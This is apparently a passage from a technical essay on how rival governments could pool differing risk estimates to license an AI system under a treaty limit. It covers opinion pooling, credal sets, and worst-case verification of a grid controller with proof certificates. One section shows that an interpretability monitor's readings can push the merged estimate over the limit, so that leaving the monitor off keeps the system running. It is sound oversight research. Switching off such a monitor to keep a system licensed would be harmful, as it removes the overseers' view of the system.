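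Something similar can happen to A and B. Suppose A's 1.7% consists of 1.6% for a grid failure and 0.1% for a financial crash, while B's 0.3% consists of 0.05% for a grid failure and 0.25% for a crash. A geometric pool over grid failure, crash and neither puts serious harm at about 0.44%, compared with 0.72% when harm is a single outcome, even though neither government's beliefs have changed. The linear pool stays at 1.0%. Dividing harm into finer categories can lower the geometric pool's probability of harm but never raise it, so a government that wants to deploy the system has a reason to ask for a long list of hazards.

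János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that when there are at least three possible worlds, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. The main reason is that if two events, such as a flood and a blackout, can't both happen, the collective probability of "flood or blackout" must be the sum of their collective probabilities. A rule that uses only the parties' probabilities for each event must therefore give the same result whether it is applied before or after adding each party's probabilities for the two events. Weighted sums are the only rules that do this without producing negative probabilities, and unanimity requires the weights to add up to 1.

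Albert Madansky had already shown in 1964 that a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one party has all the weight. So no rule can meet the first three requirements and give weight to more than one party.

Geometric pools give up eventwise independence and keep the other two properties. Evidence multiplies each world's probability by a factor, and because the weights sum to 1, pooling leaves that factor unchanged. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, singled out the geometric pool under certain technical conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, later described every externally Bayesian rule. Dietrich and List don't find the extra conditions compelling in themselves, so the axiomatic case for geometric pooling is less tidy than the one for linear pooling.

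### When new evidence arrives

Suppose that after A and B sign, monitors report a near miss that is ten times more likely if serious harm is coming than if it isn't. A's probability rises from 1.7% to 14.7% and B's from 0.3% to 2.9%, which average about 8.8%. If the treaty body instead updates the original average of 1.0%, it gets about 9.2%. The geometric pool gives 6.7% whether the body pools before or after updating.

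The gap between 8.8% and 9.2% wouldn't affect a 1.5% limit, but a smaller gap could if the two figures fell on either side of the limit. For example, evidence that is 1.51 times as likely if harm is coming as if it isn't gives 1.499% by one route and 1.502% by the other. Such close cases would be rare, but Dietrich and List warn that anyone who controls when information is released could use the discrepancy to manipulate the result, and each government will control much of the relevant information.

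Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this is much of an objection to linear pooling. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horse racing, but Daniel thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday and Fang thought it very unlikely. They then learn that Sugar did win. Daniel's record is now the better one, so he should have more weight from here on, whereas the externally Bayesian requirement keeps the weights fixed. Howard Raiffa worked out in 1968 how much the weights must change for the linear pool to give one consistent answer. If E is the evidence, A's new weight is

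w × a(E) / (w × a(E) + (1 − w) × b(E))

For the near miss, A's weight rises from 50% to about 53%, and averaging the updated beliefs with that weight gives the correct 9.2%. A treaty could include this formula. B would then have to accept that each piece of evidence may reduce its influence as well as change its beliefs.

### Safeguards that fail independently

A world model for a complex system usually treats some of its parts as independent. Suppose both governments think that two safeguards fail independently. A thinks each fails with probability 10%, so both fail with probability 1%. B puts each at 2%, so both fail with probability 0.04%. The linear pool gives each safeguard a 6% chance of failing and puts the chance that both fail at 0.52%. Independent failures would make that figure 0.36%, so the pool doesn't preserve the independence that both governments assume.

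Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, proved that linear pools can't avoid this. Take three outcomes, X, Y and Z. A gives them probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and B gives them 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Both governments regard "X or Y" as independent of "Y or Z", since in each case one event is certain and the other has probability 1/2. In the linear pool, "X or Y" has probability 1 − w/2 and "Y or Z" has probability 1/2 + w/2, while Y, the outcome they share, has probability 1/2. For the two events to be independent, we need

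(1 − w/2)(1/2 + w/2) = 1/2

which simplifies to w(1 − w) = 0. One government must have all the weight. Genest and Wagner, in *Further evidence against independence preservation*, extended the negative result in 1987 to a much wider class of rules. Geometric pooling does keep the two safeguards independent if their failures are all that the model contains, but it offers no such guarantee in larger models.

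Lehrer and Wagner respond by dropping the requirement. Someone who sets odds on a horse race may find that "a or b wins" happens to be independent of "b or c wins", and is unlikely to care whether the group's odds preserve this. That seems right when the independence is a coincidence of the numbers. But engineers often design safeguards to fail independently, and that independence reflects how the system works.

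Even so, the link between the safeguards' failures in the pooled figures may be reasonable. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that averaging is correct when one of several alternatives holds and the weights are their probabilities. If either A or B is right about the failure rates, then the failure of one safeguard is evidence for A's higher rates, which makes a failure of the other more likely. Engineers might mistakenly average each safeguard's failure rate separately and multiply the results. They would then report 0.36%, when the average of the two complete models is 0.52%.

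### Where the weights could come from

With equal weights, the parties don't have to judge each other. Dietrich and List think linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure, but not as a way to make the best use of evidence. The parties still have to decide who counts as a party, though. If an ally of B joins the treaty and also says 0.3%, the equally weighted average falls from 1.0% to 0.77%, even if the ally just copied B's analysis.

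Weights based on expertise would vary by event, since no party is an expert on everything, and the combined probabilities might then not add up to 100%. Suppose A has the better engineers and B the better economists, so the treaty uses A's probability for a grid failure and B's for a financial crash. A gives 10% to a grid failure, 0% to a crash and 90% to neither. B gives 0% to a grid failure, 10% to a crash and 90% to neither. The combined probabilities are 10%, 10% and 90%, which add up to 110%. In a linear pool, each party's weight must therefore be the same for every event. Dalrymple's 2022 draft lets parties defer to each other on separate pieces of the model. This may avoid the problem if each piece describes how one thing responds to another, since modellers can choose those responses separately.

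The philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed that the members of a group rate each other's expertise, then average the ratings repeatedly until everyone has the same set of weights. This might suit colleagues, but suppose A gives itself 80% of the weight and B 20%, while B gives itself 90% and A 10%. B ends up with two-thirds of the weight only because it rates itself more highly than A rates itself.

Weights based on track records look more objective. With Raiffa's formula, a hundred deployments without serious harm would raise B's weight from 50% to about 80%, since such a run has a probability of 74% on B's estimate and 18% on A's. But the governments need weights before the first deployment. They could instead use their records of forecasting smaller incidents. The government with the worse record would very likely object that predicting minor faults is a different skill from predicting catastrophes.

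Mathematicians have also studied which weights are best. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools*, for instance, derives them for a group of Bayesians who share a prior distribution (their probabilities before they see any evidence) and a loss function (a measure of how bad each error is), but rival governments may share neither.

### How accurate averages are

Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed a literature of more than 200 items and found that combining forecasts generally improves accuracy and that simple methods often do well. Arithmetic explains part of why averaging helps. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the probability that polio will disappear by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. If we score each forecast by its squared distance from the truth (1 if polio disappears, 0 if it doesn't), the three have an average error of about 0.297 whichever happens. Their average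 forecast, 50%, has an error of 0.25. Under this scoring, the error of the average forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts, although it may be larger than the error of the best one.

Elkin and Pettigrew also describe an accuracy argument for linear pools. Under a broad family of accuracy scores, if a group adopts a distribution that is not a linear pool of its members' distributions, there is another distribution that every member expects to be more accurate. The argument does not determine the weights, and each member still expects its own distribution to be the most accurate.

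The case for averaging is strongest when the parties have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling in that situation. If A and B had exchanged all their test results and incident reports, neither party's probability would reflect evidence the other lacked, and a probability between the two would be a sensible guess.

Governments rarely share everything they know. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two analysts, one in Russia and one in the United States, who follow their local news and so know different things about the same events. Averaging their forecasts loses some of that information. Forecasters often correct for this by *extremizing*, which means moving the average further from 50%, and Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments.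 In a model by Satopää and co-authors, the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

For a rare catastrophe, extremizing could be a serious mistake. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and a common method multiplies the logarithm of the pooled odds by some factor. A factor of 1.5 would take the geometric pool from 0.72% to about 0.06%, as though the governments had started from 50% and their evidence had brought them down. They may have started much lower. If A and B began with the same probability and then saw independent evidence, the correct rule, a form of *multiplicative pooling*, is

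combined odds = A's odds × B's odds / starting odds

Governments A and B report probabilities of 1.7% and 0.3%. If both started at 1%, A's evidence was alarming and B's was reassuring, and the combined probability is about 0.5%. If both started at 0.1%, both found worrying evidence, and the combined probability is about 4.9%. The same two reports can therefore support either accepting or rejecting the system.

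Even unanimous acceptance can be a mistake. Suppose both governments initially estimated the risk at 0.4%, and separate evidence has led each to raise its estimate to 1.2%. Each accepts the system on its own estimate, and both the linear and the geometric pool stay at 1.2%, but the risk given the combined evidence is about 3.5%.

The forecasting record is also weak evidence about catastrophes, because nobody can score predictions of a harm that has never happened. The same problem applies to the Gaia Network's models.

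### Whether A has reason to defer

A has good reason to move towards B's probability if it reflects something A doesn't know. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. *Common knowledge* means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

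To prove this, let K be everything that is common knowledge between A and B. Divide K into cases according to what A has privately learned. A's probability for the event must be the same number, q, in every case, since otherwise A's probability wouldn't be common knowledge. So the event's probability given K as a whole is also q. By the same argument, B's probability equals the event's probability given K, so A's and B's probabilities are equal.

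Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by thinking every bias equally likely, and each makes one private toss. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Averaging gives the right answer here. But if both had seen heads, both would have announced 2/3 and then moved to 3/4, while the average would have stayed at 2/3.

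When one announcement isn't enough, people can revise their beliefs and announce again. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that this ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite, but it may take a long time. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses Scott Aaronson's upper bound on the number of messages needed once people have a common prior. For two governments that want to be within half a percentage point of each other with 95% probability, the bound is around 32 million messages, ignoring a constant factor. That is a worst case, and real exchanges may be far quicker. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies a version in which people tell each other which action they expect to be best, and finds that even simple problems can require arbitrarily long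 exchanges.

If A and B announce 1.7% and 0.3% and neither changes its estimate, at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false. The governments may not trust each other's announcements, since either could gain by exaggerating. They may suspect each other of faulty reasoning, which Aumann accepts can cause even people who respect each other to keep disagreeing. Or they may have started from different priors. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information would have the same probabilities, and so the same priors. Aumann is more cautious. He writes that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not when the differences in priors are "innate".

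Averaging A's and B's probabilities is hard to justify whether they disagree because of different evidence or different priors. If each has secret reports, they should share what they can and update, and the probability they reach may lie outside the range between their original estimates. If they have different priors, A learns nothing new about the world from B's estimate and has no special reason to adopt the average.

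One reply is that A should allow for its own mistakes. The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Neither has reason to think they are better at arithmetic than the other, so each should take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. Christensen adds that neither should dismiss the other's answer merely because it conflicts with the reasoning in dispute. This could move A some way towards B if A regards B's scientists as equally competent and well informed, but a government that has spent years accusing the other of concealing accidents won't see them that way.

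A could also accept the pool without believing it. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, in which everyone adopts the collective opinion, from a compromise, in which people use it only when acting for the group. A might agree to act on 1.0% because it wants the treaty, or expects to gain from similar compromises later. But if the treaty body insured outsiders against serious harm and charged 10 million for each policy that pays out 1,000 million, A would expect to lose 7 million on every policy. A would have the same reason to doubt a certificate that used the 1.0% figure.

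## Merging the parties' sets of probabilities

Government A expected to lose money on the treaty body's insurance because the body priced its policies using a 1.0% probability of serious harm, which A considers too low. The body could avoid this by using a set of distributions that includes both governments' beliefs. A's distributions put the probability of serious harm between 0.5% and 1.9%, and B's put it between 0.1% and 0.8%. If the body charged at least 19 million for a policy that pays out 1,000 million, neither government would expect a loss under any distribution it considers credible.

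Call A's credal set S and B's credal set T. The *convex hull* of the two sets contains all their distributions and all mixtures of these:

{ w × a + (1 − w) × b : a in S, b in T, w anywhere from 0 to 1 }

The *intersection* contains only the distributions that both governments consider credible:

{ p : p in S and p in T }

The *weighted average* has the same formula as the hull, except that the governments fix A's weight w in advance:

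{ w × a + (1 − w) × b : a in S, b in T }

| Operation | Probability of serious harm | Within the 1.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.1% to 1.9% | No |
| Intersection | 0.5% to 0.8% | Yes |
| Equally weighted average | 0.3% to 1.35% | Yes |

A objects to the system because the risk might be as high as 1.9%, and that figure survives only in the hull.

### The hull as common ground

Isaac Levi distinguished the consensus people reach by investigating a question from the consensus they need before they start. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, apply this idea to merging beliefs. People who disagree can find common ground by relying only on what they all believe and suspending judgement on the rest. With probabilities, they suspend judgement by keeping every distribution that any of them considers credible, along with the possible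 compromises between those distributions. A and B still both rule out a risk below 0.1% or above 1.9%. On Levi's view, a single averaged probability is more like the result of a vote or a bargain, because no evidence has led either government to it.

In *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, Troffaes (2006) explains the difference between the hull and the intersection in terms of trust. Trusting someone here means being willing to accept every decision they make about buying gambles. With the hull, every expert trusts the person who merges the opinions, while with the intersection that person trusts every expert. A treaty needs the governments to trust the treaty body, which is a good reason to prefer the hull.

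A mixture of two probabilities is never larger than the larger of the two, so the hull's upper probability is the highest upper probability of any party. The system therefore meets the safety limit under the hull exactly when it meets the limit under each party's own beliefs. If an ally of B joins the treaty and copies B's analysis, the hull stays the same, but the upper end of an equally weighted average would fall from 1.35% to about 1.17%.

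Stewart and Ojea Quintana extend an argument, going back to Peter Walley in 1982, that the impossibility results for pooling into a single distribution are a reason to use sets. They prove that the hull satisfies eventwise independence, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity together, once each is restated for sets. Their proofs are for parties who each hold one distribution. For parties who already hold sets, they propose the hull of the union but leave its properties to later work.

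### Mixtures that no party believes

If A's only probability were 1.7% and B's were 0.3%, the hull would include 1.0%, which neither believes. As with a single government's set, such mixtures don't affect whether a fixed limit is met. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove more generally in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that two sets of distributions give the same range of expected scores under every scoring rule exactly when they have the same hull.

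The mixtures can matter when governments choose between options. Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Kyburg and Pittarelli point out in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* that an option can be admissible for the hull without being admissible for the original set. Suppose full deployment is worth 100 − 10,000h (in millions), where h is the probability of serious harm, a limited trial is worth 30 − 2,500h, and doing nothing is worth 0. At B's 0.3%, full deployment is best, with an expected value of 70 million. At A's 1.7%, doing nothing is best. At 1.0%, the trial is best, with an expected value of 5 million, while full deployment breaks even. The hull therefore permits a trial that neither government thinks is the best option, and that A expects to lose 12.5 million. Levi would regard the trial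 as a possible compromise, but A may not.

Each mixture is also a linear pool, so it can destroy an independence that every party accepts. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, imagine two meteorologists who disagree about a biased coin and tomorrow's weather in Riga. The first gives heads 20% and rain 40%, and the second gives heads 60% and rain 55%. Both regard the coin as irrelevant to the weather, so the first gives heads and rain together 8% and the second gives them 33%. The equal mixture gives heads 40%, rain 47.5% and both together 20.5%, but if heads and rain were independent in the mixture, the probability of both would be 19%.

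Elkin and Wheeler argue that meteorologists who adopted the mixture but still believed the coin and the weather were independent could be exploited. They would sell a ticket that pays €100 on heads and rain for €20.50, and one that pays €225 on tails and rain for €60.75, because both prices are fair under the mixture. If the coin and the weather are independent, the two tickets are together worth about €83.13, but the meteorologists have sold them for €81.25. They could avoid the loss by giving up their belief in independence, but then they should be willing to pay to learn the result of the coin toss to help them forecast the weather.

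That would be absurd for a coin and the weather, but Elkin and Wheeler describe a case in which the new dependence is reasonable. Two urns have the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white and one red. One person is sure the balls are mostly red, and another is sure they are mostly white. Each initially thinks a draw from one urn is no evidence about the other. Once they discover their disagreement, a red ball from the first urn becomes strong evidence about the second. Someone who gives the two views equal weight would raise the probability of drawing red from the second urn from 50% to about 98%.

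The reason the governments disagree determines whether a treaty's safeguards are more like the coin and the weather or like the urns. Suppose A puts the failure rate of each of two safeguards at 10%, and B puts it at 2%. If A's figures are higher because A believes that operators ignore warnings, then one failure makes the other more likely. If A's figures come from unrelated engineering judgements, there is no such link.

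Although the mixtures inside the hull do not keep the two safeguards independent, the hull's range for one safeguard is still 2% to 10% after the other fails. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the hull always preserves irrelevance in this sense. They also note that a plain list of the parties' distributions, without the mixtures, keeps the independence and meets every other requirement the hull meets. Elkin and Wheeler likewise think theorists should allow convexity but not require it. The treaty body could therefore keep the list and still get the same answer about the 1.5% limit.

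### The intersection

The intersection makes sense when each party has good grounds for what it rules out. Suppose A has seen reports of near misses that rule out any risk below 0.5%, and B has engineering data that rule out anything above 0.8%. If both are right, the risk lies between those figures. Troffaes describes taking the intersection as a widely used rule for experts who do not conflict, because it extracts as much information as possible from each.

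In the example, however, the 0.8% that brings the system within the limit comes entirely from B. To accept it, A must accept B's grounds for ruling out every probability between 0.8% and 1.9%. If B's data had persuaded A, A would already have narrowed its own set, leaving little to merge. Whenever the sets overlap, a system passes under the intersection if even one government's beliefs would pass it, which is close to the opposite of what a treaty requires.

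The sets may also fail to overlap. Suppose A receives new reports and raises its lower figure from 0.5% to 1.2%, so that its range is 1.2% to 1.9%. The hull stays at 0.1% to 1.9%, the equally weighted average becomes 0.65% to 1.35%, and the intersection is empty. If a verifier requires every distribution in the merged set to meet the limit, an empty set lets every policy pass, since it contains no distribution that could break the limit. The verifier therefore has to check first that the set is not empty.

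One could use the intersection when the sets overlap and the hull when they don't. Troffaes warns that this rule is unstable, because a tiny change in one expert's opinion can produce a huge change in the result. If A's range started at exactly 0.8%, the intersection would be just 0.8% and the system would pass. If it started at 0.81%, the rule would switch to the hull, raising the upper probability to 1.9%, and the system would fail.

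*Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids empty intersections by considering only sets that all contain some common core. Negotiators could do the same by agreeing at the start on at least one distribution that every government will keep in its set. That would be easy for governments that nearly agree, but those whose ranges don't overlap would have to settle part of their dispute first.

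Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, proposes letting the experts bet against each other until their ranges meet. In his example, one expert puts an event between 20% and 30%, and another puts it between 40% and 50%. Both find it worthwhile to bet at odds between 30% and 40%. As the stakes grow, each becomes warier of betting more, and their odds converge. If the second expert is twice as tolerant of financial risk as the first, the odds meet at about 36.5%, which is closer to the second expert's range.

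The odds in this example converge because the experts' finances change, not because the experts learn anything about the event. The result is the geometric pool of 30% and 40%, weighted by tolerance for financial risk. If A and B started from 1.2% and 0.8%, and B were twice as tolerant as A, they would meet at about 0.92%. A would still believe that the risk was at least 1.2%, and would also have to wonder whether B could pay its debts after a catastrophe.

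### The weighted average

An equally weighted average of the two sets treats A and B symmetrically and keeps some of the uncertainty that would be lost in a single number. It is easy to calculate, because its lower and upper probabilities are the averages of the two governments' lower and upper probabilities. But Nau finds the theoretical reason for averaging such bounds unclear, and choosing the weights raises all the same difficulties as before. A would need about 64% of the weight for its objection to push the upper probability above 1.5%.

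Troffaes thinks it "a bit ridiculous" to state exact weights for experts who can't state exact probabilities. If the governments agreed only that A deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, the merged range would be 0.26% to 1.46%, and the system would narrowly pass. With A's weight between 30% and 70%, the upper probability would be 1.57% and the system would fail. If they agreed on nothing about the weights, the result would be the hull. The average has a narrower range because it assumes the governments agree on how much each one's opinion should count, and rivals are unlikely to agree on that.

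Nau also proposes a different kind of average. Each expert states several probability ranges for the same event, and the share of a limited betting stake they would risk on each. They risk more on the wider ranges, in which they have more confidence. The merged belief weights these statements by each expert's total stake. If the experts conflict, the merged set loses some of its confidence instead of becoming empty. In one example, an expert whose upper probability is 40% and another whose lower probability is 50% are only 5% incoherent by Nau's measure. The method respects unanimity and gives the same result whether the experts update before or after merging. However, a government that could afford a larger stake would have more influence over the safety proof, whether or not it knew more about the danger.

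### Updating the merged set

The most direct way to update a credal set C on evidence E is to condition each distribution in it separately, leaving out any that give E a probability of zero:

{ p(· | E) : p in C and p(E) > 0 }

Suppose monitors report a near miss that both governments consider ten times as likely if serious harm is coming as if it isn't. A's range rises to 4.8% to 16.2%, and B's to 1.0% to 7.5%. The hull of the updated sets runs from 1.0% to 16.2%, which is also the range we get by updating the original hull.

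By Bayes' theorem, updating a mixture of two distributions gives a mixture of the updated distributions, but with different weights. The change of weights doesn't affect the hull, which contains the mixtures for every weight. The weighted average does depend on the order, and its upper probability is 12.0% if the governments average first and 11.8% if they update first.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, extend the result to other kinds of updating. These include one version of *Jeffrey conditioning*, a method for updating on evidence that makes an event more or less likely without making it certain. Monitors' reports will often be evidence of that kind. Stewart and Ojea Quintana note that no rule for merging beliefs into a single distribution works with so many kinds of updating.

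Caprio and colleagues stress that there is no single correct way to update a credal set, and that different rules can behave quite differently. Conditioning each distribution separately is a natural choice, but it allows dilation, in which new evidence widens a range of probabilities.

Dilation can arise from merging alone, even if neither government has any Knightian uncertainty of its own. Suppose both put the probability of serious harm at exactly 1%, so the system passes. The treaty body then installs a monitor that examines the system's internal workings and gives a high or a low reading. Both governments think that if no harm is coming, the two readings are equally likely. But A thinks that if harm is coming, the monitor will read high with probability 90%, while B has a different theory of how the system works and says 10%. After a high reading, A's probability of harm is

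(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5)

or about 1.8%. B's is about 0.2%. After a low reading, the figures are the other way round. Either way, the merged range goes from exactly 1% to between 0.2% and 1.8%, and the system breaks the 1.5% limit.

If the limit applies again after every reading, the treaty body knows before switching on the monitor that it will have to shut down the AI system. It can keep the system running only by leaving the monitor off. Yet each government alone would find the monitor useful. A would keep the system running after a low reading and stop it after a high one, and B would do the reverse.

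The governments could avoid the shutdown by certifying a policy that covers both outcomes before anyone sees a reading. Both governments put the risk of running the system whatever the monitor shows at 1%, so that policy passes. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to provide this consistency over time. But after a high reading, A would have to tolerate a system that it then considered 1.8% likely to cause serious harm, and it might well withdraw. Where possible, it would be better to test the monitor on systems whose behaviour the governments already understand, and to agree on what a high reading means before it affects any licence.

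### Whether merged sets are too wide

Nau objects that a union of credal sets can only grow as more people join, and that it reflects the least informative opinions in the group. A larger group should be able to reach a more precise view. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) gives an extreme case, in which one source puts an event's probability close to 0, another close to 1, and all the others agree on a figure in between. The hull covers almost the whole range, however many sources agree. In a treaty with twenty signatories, a single government that claimed total ignorance could block every system, and no test result would change that government's range.

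Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that how merging should behave depends on its purpose. Someone who treats the opinions as evidence, like a patient who has seen several doctors, should give the better-informed ones more influence and may well get a narrower range. People who want common ground should expect less of it as the group grows. The two authors accept that using the hull is in one sense refusing to aggregate, but they see no reason why a group's opinion must be an average.

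This reply seems right for a treaty, because A's consent is necessary and adopting a narrower set doesn't make A less worried. But the width of the hull doesn't show whether A has good grounds for its worry or is just being stubborn, and the rule gives both kinds of objection the same force. The other governments may eventually have to choose between persuading A and going ahead without it.

A little evidence may be enough to change the system's decision. Suppose both governments consider a test result 1.3 times as likely if no harm is coming as if harm is coming. That result would reduce A's upper probability of harm from 1.9% to about 1.47%. The system would then pass on the hull, without anyone having to discount A's beliefs.

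The hull is sometimes too narrow. In the earlier example, both governments started at 0.4% and moved to 1.2% on separate evidence. The hull contains only 1.2%, although the combined evidence supports about 3.5%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana don't regard this as a defect, because information that only one party has is not yet common ground. That is reasonable as an account of consensus, but governments that use the hull will avoid this mistake only if they share their evidence before they merge their beliefs.

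The hull can also leave out combinations of the parties' views. Suppose a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail, and both governments think they fail independently. A puts the first safeguard's failure rate at 20% and the second's at 4%, while B reverses these figures. Both governments calculate a 0.8% risk of catastrophe, and every mixture in the hull gives the same risk. But if A is right about the first safeguard and B is right about the second, the risk is 4%. The governments could include this possibility by merging their beliefs about each safeguard separately, which would give a range of 0.16% to 4%. Dalrymple's 2022 draft would suit this approach because it records disagreements piece by piece.

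Merging is harder still if the governments' models describe different possibilities. In *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities*, Ojea Quintana proposes that the parties build a larger space of possibilities that includes every distinction any of them makes, and suspend judgement where they need to. Suppose B's model includes financial crashes and A's doesn't mention them. A's beliefs are then compatible with any probability of a crash from 0 to 100%. Unless A filled this gap, the hull would have the same range, and no system could meet a limit on the risk of a crash. A would have to form a view about crashes, or agree to rely on B's, before the merged set could help with that question.

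## Proving a system safe under every party's model

An AI system acts over many steps, and its policy responds to what happens along the way, so a verifier has to calculate the probability of harm from a model of each step. Merging governments' models one step at a time can give a different result from merging their final probabilities, so a system can pass under one method and fail under the other.

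Suppose governments A and B want to license a controller for a regional power grid. Serious harm occurs if a fault gets past the automatic protection and the operators then fail to contain it. In A's model, the probability that a fault gets past the protection is at most 20%, and the probability that the operators then fail is at most 5%. In B's model, these limits are 5% and 20% respectively. Both governments therefore put the risk of serious harm at no more than 1%, so both accept the controller under their 1.5% limit.

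### Checking a policy step by step

The usual model for such problems is a *Markov decision process*. It lists the states the world can be in, the available actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. Once a policy has settled the action in every state, only chance remains. Let x(s) be the probability of eventually reaching serious harm from state s. It is 1 in the harmful state, 0 in states from which harm can no longer happen, and elsewhere

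x(s) = Σ p(s′) x(s′)

where p(s′) is the probability that s′ comes next. *Value iteration* solves these equations by starting with 0 everywhere except the harmful state, then recalculating each state from its successors until the numbers settle. With A's highest figures, the first pass gives 5% for the state after a fault and the second gives 1% for the start.

An *interval* Markov decision process has a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a contest in which the policy picks an action and an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks any distribution the ranges allow. *Robust* Markov decision processes generalise this to sets of distributions of any shape. Worst-case value iteration uses the distribution that is worst for the policy:

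x(s) = max { Σ p(s′) x(s′) : p in C(s) }

where C(s) is the set of distributions allowed for the next step from s.

When each probability is given as a range, the maximum risk is easy to find. Suppose three possible next states lead to harm with probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0, and the chances of entering them are 5–15%, 10–30% and 60–80%. The worst case gives each state its minimum, which uses up 75%, and then assigns the other 25% starting with the most dangerous state. The first gets 15%, the second 25% and the third 60%, so the worst-case risk is 2%. This method avoids checking every corner of the set of possible distributions. In a family of examples that Bahmani and colleagues describe, a single step with 21 possible outcomes has almost 3.9 million corners.

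Current tools can handle fairly large models. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) reports tests on 35 models with up to tens of millions of transition probabilities. The largest took 30 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 1,235 seconds in PRISM, an established verification program. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, solved robust models with a million states in under a minute.

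They also pointed out that PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl had no reliable rule for when to stop on interval models. This is a serious defect in a safety check because value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so a program that stops too early reports a risk that is too low. Meggendorfer and colleagues' method can bound its error at any point in the calculation for many kinds of robust model.

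### What the certificate contains

With a proof certificate, the parties don't need to know when or why the solver stopped. The certificate lists a number y(s) for each state. The checker confirms that y is 1 in the harmful state and that everywhere else

y(s) ≥ max { Σ p(s′) y(s′) : p in C(s) }

If this holds, the true risk from each state s is at most y(s). Value iteration starts with numbers no larger than y, and recalculating from smaller numbers never gives larger results, so its estimates never rise above y. A's certificate for the grid controller would list 1% for the start, 5% for the state after a fault, 100% for harm and 0% for safety.

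Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, developed fixed point certificates for ordinary Markov decision processes and proved their checker correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their approach should carry over to checking one policy against a set of models, provided nature can choose a model separately in each state. Because the policy is fixed, only nature has choices left, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that nature's problem is itself a Markov decision process.

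The verified checker took a few seconds on models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds on models with up to a million. Producing the certificates was harder, and above 10 million states the software usually exceeded its 15-minute limit. A system of 20 components that each work or don't has about a million states, and one of 24 has nearly 17 million. Faster computers help only a little, because each extra component doubles the number of states. Engineers would have to simplify a model of a national grid drastically before anyone could certify a policy in it, and the parties would then have to agree that the simplification left out nothing important.

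The verified part also excludes the software that turns a readable description of the model into a table of states. A mistake in that software would leave A with a valid proof about a model it never approved.

### One proof or one for each party

For a fixed policy, each model gives a probability distribution over complete runs of the system. As with single probabilities, a mixture of two models never gives harm a higher probability than the worse of the two does, so the worst case over the convex hull is the worst of the parties' own worst cases.

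One proof against the hull is equivalent to separate proofs for each party's model. The treaty body could publish a policy with two certificates, and each government would check the one based on the model it trusts. Neither government would have to accept anything about the other's model. A government could also keep its model secret and produce its own certificate, but the others would then have to trust the result without checking it.

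A shared model is still useful. Whoever searches for the policy needs to see every party's model, since a change that satisfies A may make the policy fail in B's model. A shared model also requires the parties to describe harm in the same terms, so that their certificates concern the same event. And it lets them examine combinations that no single party believes, such as A's 20% for the automatic protection combined with B's 20% for the operators. Neither certificate in the bundle covers that combination.

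### Merging at each step

The equivalence holds only if the hull consists of mixtures of complete runs. An equal mixture then amounts to a single coin toss before the run that decides whose model is correct. A fault gets past the protection with probability 12.5%. Such a fault is evidence for A's model, in which the operators are more reliable, so the probability that they then fail to contain it is 8%. The risk is 8% of 12.5%, which is still 1%.

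Engineers might instead average the two models' transition probabilities, which is like tossing the coin again at every step. Or they might assume that whichever model is worse applies at each step.

| Model | Fault gets past protection | Operators then fail | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| B's | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Equal mixture of complete runs | 12.5% | 8% | 1% |
| Average at each step | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.56% |
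| Worst case at each step | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Under both kinds of step-by-step merging, the controller breaks the 1.5% limit, although both governments accept it. The averaged model is riskier than either of its source models, so checking only A's and B's models is not enough if the merged set includes such averages. In an exercise on this point, Grand-Clément asks readers to show that the worst transition probabilities may lie in the interior of a set.

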